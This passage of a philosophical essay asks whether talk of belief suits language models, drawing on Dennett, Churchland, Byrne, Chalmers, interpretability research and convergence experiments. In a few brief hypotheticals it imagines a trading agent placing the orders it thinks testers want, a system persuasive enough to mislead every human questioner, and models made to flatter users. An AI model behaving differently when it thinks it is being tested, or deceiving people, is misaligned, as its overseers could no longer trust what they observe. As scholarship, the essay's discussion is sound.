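But she can ask more questions. Seventeen well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the state, because 2^17 is about 131,000. Doctors similarly build a three-dimensional picture of a patient from many flat X-rays. So although each sentence loses information, many sentences together may still capture the deeper reality. They will miss it if our language has no words for the questions that matter, and a superhuman interpreter raises that possibility.

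Churchland also imagines people doing without language. The nerve bundle connecting the two halves of a human brain has about 200 million fibers and can carry at least 200 million bits a second, while speech carries fewer than 500. He thinks that if surgeons could build such a link between two brains, people might come to understand one another intimately "but not propositionally". Engineers could build a similar link between AI systems today. A network with 4,000 16-bit activations in one layer could pass 64,000 bits to a copy of itself at each step, whereas choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most 17. The copy can use those activations because it has the same weights. A different model would first need them translated, and how good the translation could be is an open question.

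### Dennett's reply

Dennett likes the image of the projection and uses it to explain why beliefs seem so sharply defined, but he disagrees with Churchland about what will happen to belief talk. He thinks Churchland is "playing a hunch" when he predicts that neuroscience will find a pattern so superior that everybody will switch to it. As with Brown's complicated rule for the dots, the extra accuracy of a neural description would come with "a loss of portability and a (usually unbearable) computational cost". Belief talk is portable because we can use it on a stranger, about almost any subject, within minutes of meeting her, whereas we would need a new neural description for each brain. Dennett admits that a general-purpose system better than the intentional stance is possible, and invites anyone who wants to bet on one to talk to him about the odds.

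Marc Champagne (2013) argues in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation* that Dennett is unfair to call this a hunch. On his reading, Churchland holds on principle that a finished science should leave no gaps, however long it takes to use. In the Game of Life, the eliminativist would slowly list every cell, while Dennett would describe gliders, which is quicker but sometimes wrong. Champagne nevertheless sides with Dennett, because no science works by listing everything. Astronomers use Newton's laws, which compress the record of planetary positions and leave out a great deal, instead of storing the position of every planet at every moment.

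That is a good argument against the tortoise, but not against Churchland. He says that nobody could specify the solids exactly or take account of all their neighbors, but that the "obvious approximations" would still give excellent predictions. He too compares the theory to celestial mechanics. His successor theory compresses the detail, and it competes with belief talk as Newton's astronomy competed with Ptolemy's.

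Much of what Dennett says about computational effort therefore does not apply to this version of the view. His bet is reasonable, but argument cannot settle it. A superhuman interpreter would also find most calculations easier than we do, which makes a successor to the vocabulary of belief more likely. Its speed would help less with portability, because calculating faster does not make a description that fits only one brain or network fit another.

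### Whether "belief" suits language models

The case for new words may be stronger for language models than for people. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) compares a man, Bob, with a question-answering program, BOT. Asked which country is south of Rwanda, both answer "Burundi". Bob knows that a particular person asked him, wants to inform her, and could look at a map or argue with a friend if she doubted him. BOT is built around a language model, and Shanahan holds that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow a phrase is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. For example, "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but the completed phrase states no fact.

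The nursery rhyme shows that a network can predict a word without knowing a fact, but some predictions might still involve knowledge. For example, a network might predict "Burundi" using something that works like a map of Africa. Shanahan replies that even then the network has no way to check its words against the world. He adds that Wikipedia contains the same fact, and nobody thinks Wikipedia literally believes anything.

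Another of his examples suggests that belief is the wrong unit of description. Suppose half the public adores a politician called Boris Frump and the other half loathes him. A network trained only to continue text might complete "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment half the time and an insult otherwise. It would be odd to call the network undecided about him. It has learned what two groups of people say, and the vocabulary of belief has no obvious way to describe that. After further training on human raters' preferences, the same network might answer "a well-known politician", which hardly expresses an opinion either.

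In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan asks when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it becomes more so as we add to the system. He rejects some readers' interpretation that he thinks language models can't have beliefs because they merely predict words. He finds it misleading to speak of the bare network's beliefs, because the network is passive. A chatbot at least does something, and it is natural to say that it "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of". But nobody can point to a pot across the room and ask a simple chatbot to go and see whether it is full. For Shanahan, the original use of "belief" is in situations like this, where someone goes to look and then changes what they say and do. Models that take in images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot are progressively closer to that use.

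His position is only partly a replacement view. In 2022 he suggested that living with these systems might change how we use "believes" or lead to "new words and turns of phrase". But by his 2024 standard, today's agents need fewer caveats than the chatbots he first wrote about. The trading agent can look up a profit report, find that it was wrong and cancel its order, which is a modest version of going to look at the pot.

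### Features, circuits and characters

Researchers who study the insides of language models already use units other than belief. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a weighted sum, that is strong when something specific, such as Texas or a spelling mistake, is relevant. A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they affect one another and the output. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

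A feature represents a concept, such as Texas, which is only part of a belief and is neither true nor false. The Texas features would also be active in a joke about cowboys. The circuit describes how the model gets from the question to the answer, which no list of its beliefs does. But someone who said "It thinks Dallas is in Texas, and if it thought Dallas was in California it would say Sacramento" would have predicted both answers. In this case the circuit explains why belief talk works. The component that Mechanist linked to other people's beliefs is even less of an alternative to belief vocabulary, since its label includes the word "belief".

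Other researchers describe a model as playing characters. Shanahan wrote in 2024 that we can use human terms more freely if we treat what a model does as role play. On this view, the network can produce both Frump's admirer and his critic, and the prompt and later training determine which one appears. Researchers working with Anthropic found in 2025 that some patterns of activations correspond to traits such as flattery, and that adding or removing the flattery pattern makes a model flatter its users more or less. This vocabulary works well for a network that can argue either side, but an interpreter still needs to ask what Frump's admirer believes to predict what the admirer will say next. The interpreter now attributes those beliefs to a character instead of the network.

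So all of these vocabularies still rely on the concept of belief. One reason may be that their inventors looked for things they could name. Starting from a capable system is a better way to find out whether it has useful concepts that people lack.

### Concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could decode many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't.

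AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a vector v, mostly zeros, that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ stands for the activations t moves into a rejected one. The vector scores each position, and the preferred continuation never scores lower than the rejected one. Such a vector might represent what makes the plan good, or it might fit a single position by luck.

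Schut and colleagues removed the lucky ones by using an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose a version that rarely picked the right move in positions that illustrate the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining vector better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which eliminated 27.1 percent of the remaining vectors. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both tests.

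Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles with no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
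| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from choosing AlphaZero's move 25 percent of the time to choosing it 47 percent of the time. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. No comparison group of grandmasters studied other positions, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves in general.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Schut and colleagues could describe what happened in each puzzle, but they admit that what the puzzles for one concept have in common is not obvious. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

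This is good evidence that a superhuman system can have useful high-level concepts that experts lack, and that experts can learn some of them. It is weaker evidence about concepts that nobody can learn, because the method discarded any concept that it could not teach to another network. The new concepts are also about chess, not about AlphaZero, and both the researchers and the grandmasters explained its moves by what it was trying to achieve. Belief talk would be at risk of replacement only if a system developed useful new concepts for predicting minds, as AlphaZero did for chess.

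In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper layers, which they describe as "alien". They may be right, but a low score can also mean that the human concept is still there in a form the detector can't read, as with the two activations whose product carries the information.

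### Whether different learners find the same concepts

If all capable learners tended to arrive at the same concepts, a superhuman interpreter would probably have something like our concept of belief, provided ours is a good one. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls a claim like this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A gas contains a huge number of particles, but its effect on anything far away depends on a few summary quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth proposes that most of the world is like this, that human concepts mostly pick out such summaries, and that a wide range of minds would learn roughly the same ones. A stockbroker's beliefs could be such a summary, since little else about his brain matters to the market. There could still be a better summary than belief, but the hypothesis implies that people could in time find it too.

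In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the related argument that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data. One reason they give is that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer ways of representing the world are good enough for all of them. To test for convergence, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model treated as most similar, did the same for the captions, and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models had more matches with the vision models. But the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two matches in ten, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot.

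Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then measured how similar the models still appeared. Even then, several standard measures gave larger networks higher scores. Once the researchers corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the data disappeared, though agreement on which items were close neighbors remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly finds more agreement in how items are related than in the exact distances between them.

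Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that 1,024 pictures are too few. If a collection contains only a handful of cars, any two models will match a car with the same ones. In a collection of millions, the vision model may pick out cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks out captions about the same make. With 15 million items, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement remained stable when the researchers compared each item's nearest one percent instead of its nearest ten items, so the models do share broad categories. A result in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) fits this. A program that had to match pictures to captions without having seen any pairs ranked the right partner behind 15 percent of the candidates on average, compared with 0.06 percent for CLIP, a model that learned from pairs.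 *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

None of these experiments tested concepts of mind, and the pictures and captions all came from people, so some of the agreement may reflect what people choose to photograph and write about. Huh and colleagues give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as a counterexample to their own hypothesis, because it is easy to write but hard to show in a picture. An interpreter that learned mainly from recordings of activations might have as much trouble with beliefs. If the pattern for pictures carries over to minds, we should expect a superhuman interpreter to share our rough division between believers and things like lecterns, but to classify what goes on inside a believer quite differently.

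### What a successor would have to do

A successor to belief talk would first have to predict at least as well as beliefs do across everything we use beliefs for. Suppose a set of features predicts 99 percent of the trading agent's orders and a list of its beliefs predicts 90 percent. The features might still fail to predict what the agent will tell a client, how it will respond to a correction or what it will do if the exchange closes early, while the same short list of beliefs helps predict all of these.

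The successor vocabulary must also take no more effort to use than belief talk, counting the effort of getting the data. Reading the agent's features requires access to its activations, and the firm's clients have only the agent's messages. An artificial interpreter with full access might find it easier to read the features than to work out what a rational agent would do. It could then reasonably switch to the new vocabulary while the clients went on talking about beliefs.

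Portability is the hardest requirement for a replacement vocabulary. If the firm replaces the agent with another developer's model, an engineer has to find the features again, and the concepts found in AlphaZero don't help describe a program that trades shares. "It believes that profits are up" applies to the old model, the new one and the human broker who used to do the job. If networks shared a detailed structure, engineers could carry a feature vocabulary from model to model with little work, but the experiments on convergence so far suggest that networks share only a coarse one. Belief descriptions are also less useful when a model's apparent beliefs change with the wording of a question, so for some systems even an imperfect replacement could be better.

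Even a successor vocabulary that met all these requirements would not prove that there are no beliefs. Scientists kept the word "temperature" when they learned to describe a gas by the motions of its molecules, because something in the new theory closely matches it, but they dropped "phlogiston" because nothing in the theory that replaced it was a close match. The replacement answer is right only if nothing in the better vocabulary plays roughly the role of believing that profits are up.

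## The human-standard answer: only an idealized human's verdict counts

On the human-standard answer, what someone believes depends on what a human judge would conclude if she followed our ordinary ways of attributing beliefs and made no mistakes. A superhuman interpreter therefore has no special authority about belief, whereas on the replacement answer, one with a better vocabulary could overrule us. The Martians know far more physics than the human judge, but that doesn't let them correct her, just as a brilliant visitor couldn't overrule English speakers about which sentences are good English.

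### The Ideal Interpreter

Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, states the view carefully in order to attack it. In slightly simplified form, it says:

*A subject believes that p if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter, if there were one, would be disposed to attribute that belief to her.*

The Ideal Interpreter is an idealized human being. She can't start with a list of the subject's beliefs, or the view would be trivial. The view's defenders also hold that it is true a priori, or knowable by reflection alone, so they are claiming more than that good judges of character happen to be reliable.

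Byrne finds one version of this judge in Dennett and another in Davidson. Dennett's is the "Homely Interpreter", who uses the same unspoken rules that people use to work out what somebody believes. Unlike us, she never misapplies the rules or loses concentration, and she has all the evidence that ordinary people would consider relevant, including sweating and reddening ears. Byrne suggests that she could watch the subject at home on films taken from every angle by hidden cameras. Davidson's "Radical Interpreter" works more like a scientist in a strange land, using data such as the fact that a creature produced the words "es regnet" when it was raining. The Radical Interpreter could work from a written record, but the Homely Interpreter has to see her subject, much as an art critic has to see a painting and can't judge it from a list of where the patches of color are.

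A Homely Interpreter of the trading agent would read its messages, look at its orders, see how it reacts to corrections, and conclude what a very attentive colleague would.

Dennett probably did not hold this view, at least by 1991. His definition in *True Believers* mentions the most predictive interpretation, not the one a human would give, and he later insisted that a pattern can be real even if no human could see it. Byrne nevertheless thinks the definition appears to state the view clearly.

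### Why the Martians' disagreement would not matter

Byrne explains the view using an idea that Crispin Wright and Mark Johnston developed separately. A concept is judgement-dependent if we can know a priori that it applies to exactly the things our best opinion says it applies to. "Best opinion" can't just mean "true opinion", because every concept would then be judgement-dependent. Byrne's example is moral goodness. Suppose a state of affairs is good if and only if an Impartial Observer, an idealized and unbiased human being, would judge it good. Someone from a very different society who disagrees with the Impartial Observer is then mistaken. If we also base the Impartial Observer on human beings as they actually are, the moral facts would have been the same even if our moral judgements had been different.

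If belief works this way, Nozick's argument fails at its first premise, because having beliefs doesn't depend on whether attributing them gives anyone extra predictive power. A Martian who says people have no beliefs is mistaken, and one who never considers the question isn't disagreeing with us. If we all acquired Martian powers and stopped attributing beliefs, we would still have beliefs.

This answer makes belief independent of who is watching, but only by choosing one judge in advance. Nozick complained that the line between believers and non-believers would be variable and parochial, and fixing the judge removes only the variability. Martian philosophers could define their own word by the verdicts of an ideal Martian and truly say that people lack whatever it stands for. The best reason for preferring the human judge is that "belief" is a human word, so human practice determines what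 it means. That is a good reason, but it doesn't show what Dennett wanted to show, that the Martians would miss something important by ignoring belief.

This view requires a human judge but allows nonhuman believers. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers considers a narrower view, on which the requirements for belief depend on the details of human psychology. Martians and AI systems might then lack beliefs no matter how much they seemed to have them. Chalmers thinks the word "belief" is less chauvinistic than that. The Homely Interpreter could agree with him, since she would probably conclude within minutes that a Martian that talks and makes bets has beliefs.

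### Byrne's objections

Several of Byrne's objections involve strange believers. One gives off rays that confuse any Homely Interpreter who comes near, so she never finds out what it thinks. Another has very sharp senses and believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is interpreting it. If a Homely Interpreter turned up, it would notice her and change its mind, so she could never discover that belief. Wright's work suggests repairing the view by restricting it to subjects who have an interpreter. But then it would not tell us what subjects without one believe, and the rays would still mislead the interpreter.

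The sharp-eyed believer is less of a problem with a language model, because an engineer can save the model's state and question a copy, and the original has no way of noticing. The rays are more of a problem, because a system might be so persuasive that it misled every human who questioned it. A superhuman interpreter immune to persuasion might still find out what the system really believed. It would be odd to call this interpreter wrong because a human would have been fooled.

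Byrne's next objection uses an ordinary case. You are walking alone in a forest, thinking about a philosophy book, when you glimpse a rabbit in the grass. You certainly believe for a moment that there is a rabbit ahead, but you give no sign of it and soon forget the rabbit. Looking inside your head might not help either. Even if a light bulb marked "rabbit" had lit up in your brain, we couldn't know a priori that an interpreter who saw it would get your beliefs right. What matters is what you would have done, such as telling a rabbit hunter about the rabbit if you had met one a moment later.

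So the interpreter needs to know what her subject would have done in a huge number of situations that never arose. Ordinary people and anthropologists don't have such knowledge of others. Byrne concludes that an interpreter who has it is no longer an idealized version of either, and that any argument for the view that starts from what ordinary people or anthropologists do must fail.

For a language model, this knowledge is easy to get. Suppose the trading agent reads about a strike at a parts supplier and never mentions it. An engineer can restart the agent from that point, ask whether there are any supply problems, and see whether it brings up the strike. She could do the same with thousands of other questions. The more she does this, the more she resembles a Martian computing what people would do, rather than a colleague. It seems fair to reply that she is only asking the language model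 questions, as people do all the time, but nobody could question a person this way, because a person can't be restarted.

The Homely Interpreter also has to understand her subject's language. Giving her that knowledge at the outset would assume facts about what the subject believes, but without it, nothing guarantees that an idealized English speaker who moved to China would learn Chinese. Byrne adds in a footnote that if we take the reference to a human being seriously, there could be no believers whose language human beings can't interpret. Davidson accepted this conclusion, but Byrne treats it as a possible reason to reject the view. Two AI systems that passed activations to each other might be a test case. If no human could learn to interpret the exchange, then on this view the systems would have no beliefs that only the exchange could reveal, even if a third AI system could use it to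 predict what both would do.

Byrne then considers weaker versions, including one in which the interpreter can miss some beliefs but is always right about the ones she attributes. Byrne imagines a person who looks at a cup, says it is there and reaches for it when the tea is ready. This person seems to believe that there is a cup on the table, but she may think it is an illusion and be playing along so that the trickster doesn't find out. To rule this out, the interpreter would again need to know what the person would have done in other situations. The same problem could arise with the trading agent if it took its news feed to be part of a test and placed the orders it thought the testers wanted.

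The weakest version is only that if the Ideal Interpreter would judge something to be a thinking being, it is one. Byrne admits this is very hard to refute and compares it to the Turing test, though he sees no reason why the machine should have to pass for a human. But even if this version is true, it doesn't settle whether the trading agent believes that profits are up.

### The Martian marionette

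We can tell Byrne's Interpreter any fact about a creature's insides that would show it has no beliefs, so she doesn't have to rely on behavior alone. Christopher Peacocke described a possible example in 1983. "The Body" is a human body without a brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer has a vast but finite list of conditionals that specify what a typical human would do, given any past history and current stimulation, so the Body behaves exactly like a person. Peacocke calls it "just a Martian marionette" and says it has no beliefs or desires.

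Byrne finds this verdict debatable but thinks the Ideal Interpreter view could survive it. The case would refute the view only if it mattered that thinking Martians were behind the computer. The Interpreter would then have to know whether the Martians really think, since they might be marionettes of Venusians, who might be marionettes of Plutonians, and so on. But neither the Martians nor the distance is essential. Byrne says that if we shrink the computer and put it inside The Body's skull, our opinion of its mental life should stay the same.

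If you found out that everything a friend said came from a list of prepared replies, you might well stop thinking that she believed what she said, wherever the list was stored. If most people would react this way, the Homely Interpreter would too, and a fact about inner workings could then overturn an attribution of belief that all the behavior supported.

### What could defeat an attribution to a language model

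A language model can't be a marionette of this kind. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible inputs of just 20 tokens. Even if only one in 10^50 of them made sense, a list would need 10^50 entries, far too many for the trillion or so bits in a large model's weights. So the model must use the same machinery to answer many different questions. It could still have memorized particular answers, so finding a list of them might undermine some attributions of belief but not others.

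If we discovered that an employee was secretly typing the trading agent's messages, that would be a clearer defeater. We would then attribute the beliefs to the employee.

Another candidate is that nothing lasts long enough to have the belief. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses Birch's argument that successive runs of the network, each producing one token, have too little psychological connection for any lasting entity to span them. Birch calls the character we seem to talk to a "persisting interlocutor illusion". *Where is the Mind?* rejects this conclusion and argues that the individual is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Chalmers, however, thinks an individual can continue even when the conversation passes from one model to another, if each model takes over the context from the last. Byrne's point about shrinking the computer suggests that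 scattered hardware shouldn't matter. The Homely Interpreter would probably care more about whether a correction the agent reads at one step changes what it does many steps later.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and dispositions to act. Suppose the trading agent said that profits were up. It would count against attributing that belief to the agent if nothing inside it carried this information, or if the information had no effect on what it bought. But the Homely Interpreter already tests for dispositions to act by watching behavior, so only the lack of a representation would be a purely inner defeater.

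It may be hard to establish such a defeater by examining a network's internal states alone. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a test under which an internal state counts as a belief if it does what common sense says beliefs do, and not what desires or intentions do, but the paper argues that researchers need evidence about behavior as well. Ordinary people also have no settled opinion about whether it matters how a network stores what it has read, so it isn't clear that the Homely Interpreter should care.

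Ordinary practice does allow for acting, since we don't think that an actor who says "I have poisoned the king" believes that she has. Likewise, if a user tells the trading agent to play a broker who is certain of a crash, what it says in that role is poor evidence of what it believes. We can usually tell when a person is acting, because she drops the role after the performance. To test whether the agent believes a crash is coming, we could check whether it sells its shares.

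Inconsistent answers are a weaker reason to deny that a model has beliefs. Chalmers points out that people are often wrong too. He thinks a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer seems to have a false belief. When a model's answer depends on how someone asks the question, he compares this to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person may have no definite belief on a subject.

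### Whether there is one ideal human verdict

So far the view has assumed that all ideal human judges would agree. Curry gives an example in which they might not. A priest and a deacon are discussing a parishioner who has told her Bible study group that she has doubts about Easter. The deacon takes her at her word and concludes that she doesn't believe in the resurrection. The priest concludes that she does, because she goes to Mass every Sunday and recites the creed. They agree about what she thinks, feels and does, but disagree about which thoughts, feelings and actions make up the belief.

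Other philosophers would settle this with a single norm. Davidson would choose the interpretation that makes the parishioner most intelligible as a rational agent, and Dennett would choose the one that best predicts what she does. Bruno Mölder would ask what competent members of the community would say if they had the evidence. He rejects the ideal judge as a standard because ordinary people can't meet it, so none of their attributions would count.

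Curry answers that people attribute beliefs to predict and understand one another, but also to judge people, influence them or manage how others see them. He cites evidence that ideas of what it takes to have a given belief vary between and within cultures. He concludes that interpretationists must either stop treating norms as part of what makes something a belief, which he prefers, or accept that different norms apply in different contexts. On both options, the parishioner can believe in the resurrection for the priest and not for the deacon, without either man being mistaken.

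This is a serious problem for the Ideal Interpreter. Idealizing a judge corrects errors and fills gaps in the evidence, but the priest and the deacon disagree for other reasons. If we perfected both of them, we would have two Homely Interpreters with different verdicts. The view's defenders could say that it is then indeterminate whether she believes, and Byrne would have an interpreter say so in indeterminate cases. That preserves a single verdict, but it means the priest and the deacon are both wrong to give a definite answer.

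People would disagree in the same way about the trading agent if it canceled its order after a correction but kept telling clients that profits were up. An auditor who judged it by its statements would say it still believes that profits were up, while a trader who judged it by its orders would say it doesn't.

Curry's view also makes it hard to exclude the Martians. He compares belief to color. A raspberry may look dull red to a person and brighter to a black bear, and neither misperceives it. If what you believe can depend on the deacon's idea of belief, it could presumably depend on a Martian's, as long as the Martian's idea was of how a creature takes the world to be. Belief would then be relative to the judge's idea of belief, whereas the observer-relative answer makes it relative to how much the judge can know or calculate.

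But the priest and the deacon may mean different things by "believes". Chalmers suspects that many disputes about AI systems are like this. He thinks several notions are close to the ordinary notion of belief, and that arguments over which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal. Curry thinks such conflicts are unusual, because people in the same culture teach and pressure one another to attribute beliefs in similar ways. They have had much less time to do this for language models, so we should expect more conflicts about them.

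### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers also proposes a way to talk about what language models believe without settling whether they have beliefs. He describes them as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On this view, which he calls quasi-interpretivism, a system quasi-believes that p if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes p, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists define belief in the same way, but Chalmers only stipulates what a new word means and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

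Byrne's objections don't refute a stipulated definition of "quasi-belief". The walker in the forest may show that someone can have a belief without the matching quasi-belief, and a Martian could agree that people have quasi-beliefs while denying that they have beliefs, but the definition allows both. The word "appropriate" is more difficult. If human practice decides which schemes are appropriate, the account again depends on an ideal human judge and faces Curry's problem of which one to choose.

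Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's own warning that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment has them. Congdon thinks the concept misses whatever makes language models interesting. He adds that a model's quasi-beliefs "invert instantly" if you tell it to act as a villain, so they depend too much on context to be of much use. He prefers to say that models predict and steer rather than believe and desire.

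The villain example is weaker evidence than Congdon thinks. Actors also say the opposite of what they believe when a script requires it, and we can allow for that if we know about the script. His objection would be stronger if small changes in wording had the same effect, and whether they do seems to depend on the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models are consistent enough for descriptions of their beliefs to predict their behavior well, though early models may not have been.

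### Whether interpretationism attributes too much

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), argues that interpretationism attributes mental states to AI systems that may have nothing like them. Saying that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, or that a robot vacuum wants to clean the floor, fits the machine's behavior, but in his view it suggests that the machine has the kinds of psychological states that living things have. He also objects to calling these states quasi-beliefs, because he thinks that explanations based on quasi-beliefs are "hollow" and that someone who relies on them could miss whatever unfamiliar states an AI system really has.

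DeVita argues that our ability to read minds probably evolved to work on other human beings, whose brains are like ours, and that it misfires when a machine produces fluent text. If so, our skill at reading each other's minds doesn't make our impression that language models have minds good evidence that they do. This would also be a problem for the human-standard answer, because an ideal judge who followed human practice perfectly would make the same mistake about chatbots, and the view doesn't allow us to say that she is wrong. Its defenders could reply that she also knows how the system works, and that people sometimes withdraw an attribution when they learn this, as with the ball and the magnet.

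The misfire argument also applies to the Martians. They are not human and don't have brains like ours, so our ability to read minds would be working outside its original conditions with them too, yet nobody would conclude that they have no beliefs. DeVita needs a further reason to think that language models lack beliefs. The reason he gives is that words like "believe" refer to states of minds and brains, but an interpretationist denies that a believer needs a brain, so this assumes much of what is in dispute.

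DeVita proposes describing AI systems with "cognitive graphs", which show how a system uses its stored information to turn a query into an output. A system is in a K-state, which is roughly like knowing, when it gives the one correct answer to a question such as what color the sky is. In a B-state it attaches a degree of certainty between 0 and 1 to its output, and in a D-state it ranks the possible answers by some goal and gives the best one. These terms don't imply that the system has a mind, and DeVita leaves it to experimenters to find out whether real networks work this way. But a search engine that ranks its results and reports how confident it is seems to qualify for all three states. The states are as easy to attribute as quasi-beliefs and no better at distinguishing the trading agent from a Roomba.

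## Whether exact prediction makes belief talk redundant

Nozick had to stipulate that someone could predict people exactly. An engineer who has a language model's weights can predict its next output by running the network on the same input. If exact prediction makes belief talk redundant, then talk of the model's beliefs should already be redundant for that engineer.

### What a rerun costs

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion weights, each token takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, because each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, not counting the work of reading the question, which is small if the question is short. A person doing one operation a second would need about 2.2 million years, while a chip doing 10^15 operations a second would need 0.07 seconds. In practice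 the chip would take longer because it has to keep fetching the weights from memory.

Suppose a user asks the model for the capital of France. Anyone who thinks the model knows the answer can predict that it will say Paris without carrying out any of those operations. This prediction is vaguer than the engineer's, because it leaves open whether the answer will be one word or a paragraph. But it also covers the same question in German, with a spelling mistake, or in the middle of a request for a travel plan. The engineer has to run the network again for each wording. A thousand wordings would take about 7 × 10^16 operations, or 70 seconds on the same ideal chip, and the results would cover only those thousand.

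Seventy seconds isn't long, so computing time alone gives the engineer little reason to talk about beliefs. The chess computer in the Game of Life would have taken twelve days on a much slower machine. It matters more whether her reruns are as exact as they seem, and whether she can use them to answer the questions people answer by talking about beliefs.

### When the same question gets different answers

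The program normally picks tokens at random, so an engineer needs its random numbers to reproduce an answer. Without them she can calculate how likely each next token is, but she has almost no chance of predicting a long answer word for word. Even if the most likely token had a 90 percent chance at every step, the program would pick it 500 times in a row only about once in 10^23 attempts.

Users can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the program always take the most likely token. Even then, the output usually varies from run to run. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test in which an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

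The differences come from rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, 10^20 + 0.1 − 10^20 comes to 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 10^20 − 10^20 + 0.1 comes to 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so other people's requests can change what the model tells you about Feynman. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests, it gives the same answers. Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, which many engineers had blamed, plays no part when a model is answering questions.

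When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the model slower, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same fix in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that outputs also diverge between different chips, software and levels of numerical precision. To reproduce an answer from an ordinary server, the engineer may therefore need to know what machine it ran on and how busy it was.

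These are practical obstacles that engineers can mostly remove. Even with the rounding differences, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave his date of birth. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Someone who said that the model believes Feynman was born in New York would have been right about the place every time, while someone who ran the model once and expected the same text again would have been right at most 78 times in 1,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since the second prediction is far more detailed, but it gives a numerical example of Dennett's point about the stockbroker, that many physically different events can amount to the same act.

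### What the weights leave out

An agent's behavior also depends on people and tools outside the network. For example, nobody can work out a client's reply from the trading agent's weights. Michael Winer makes a similar point in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). The Center is a nonprofit that tries to predict what networks will do by analyzing their structure, but Winer says no such analysis could show how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to count the requests.

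If a client could reply to each of the agent's messages in 100 importantly different ways, there would be 10^10 possible conversations after five replies. The engineer can run the network on any of them, but to know which one will happen, she has to predict the client, which requires asking what the client knows and wants. Afterwards, she can reproduce everything the agent did by feeding the recorded replies back in, but that doesn't count as predicting it. Nozick's Martians don't have this problem, because they can use physics to predict the clients too.

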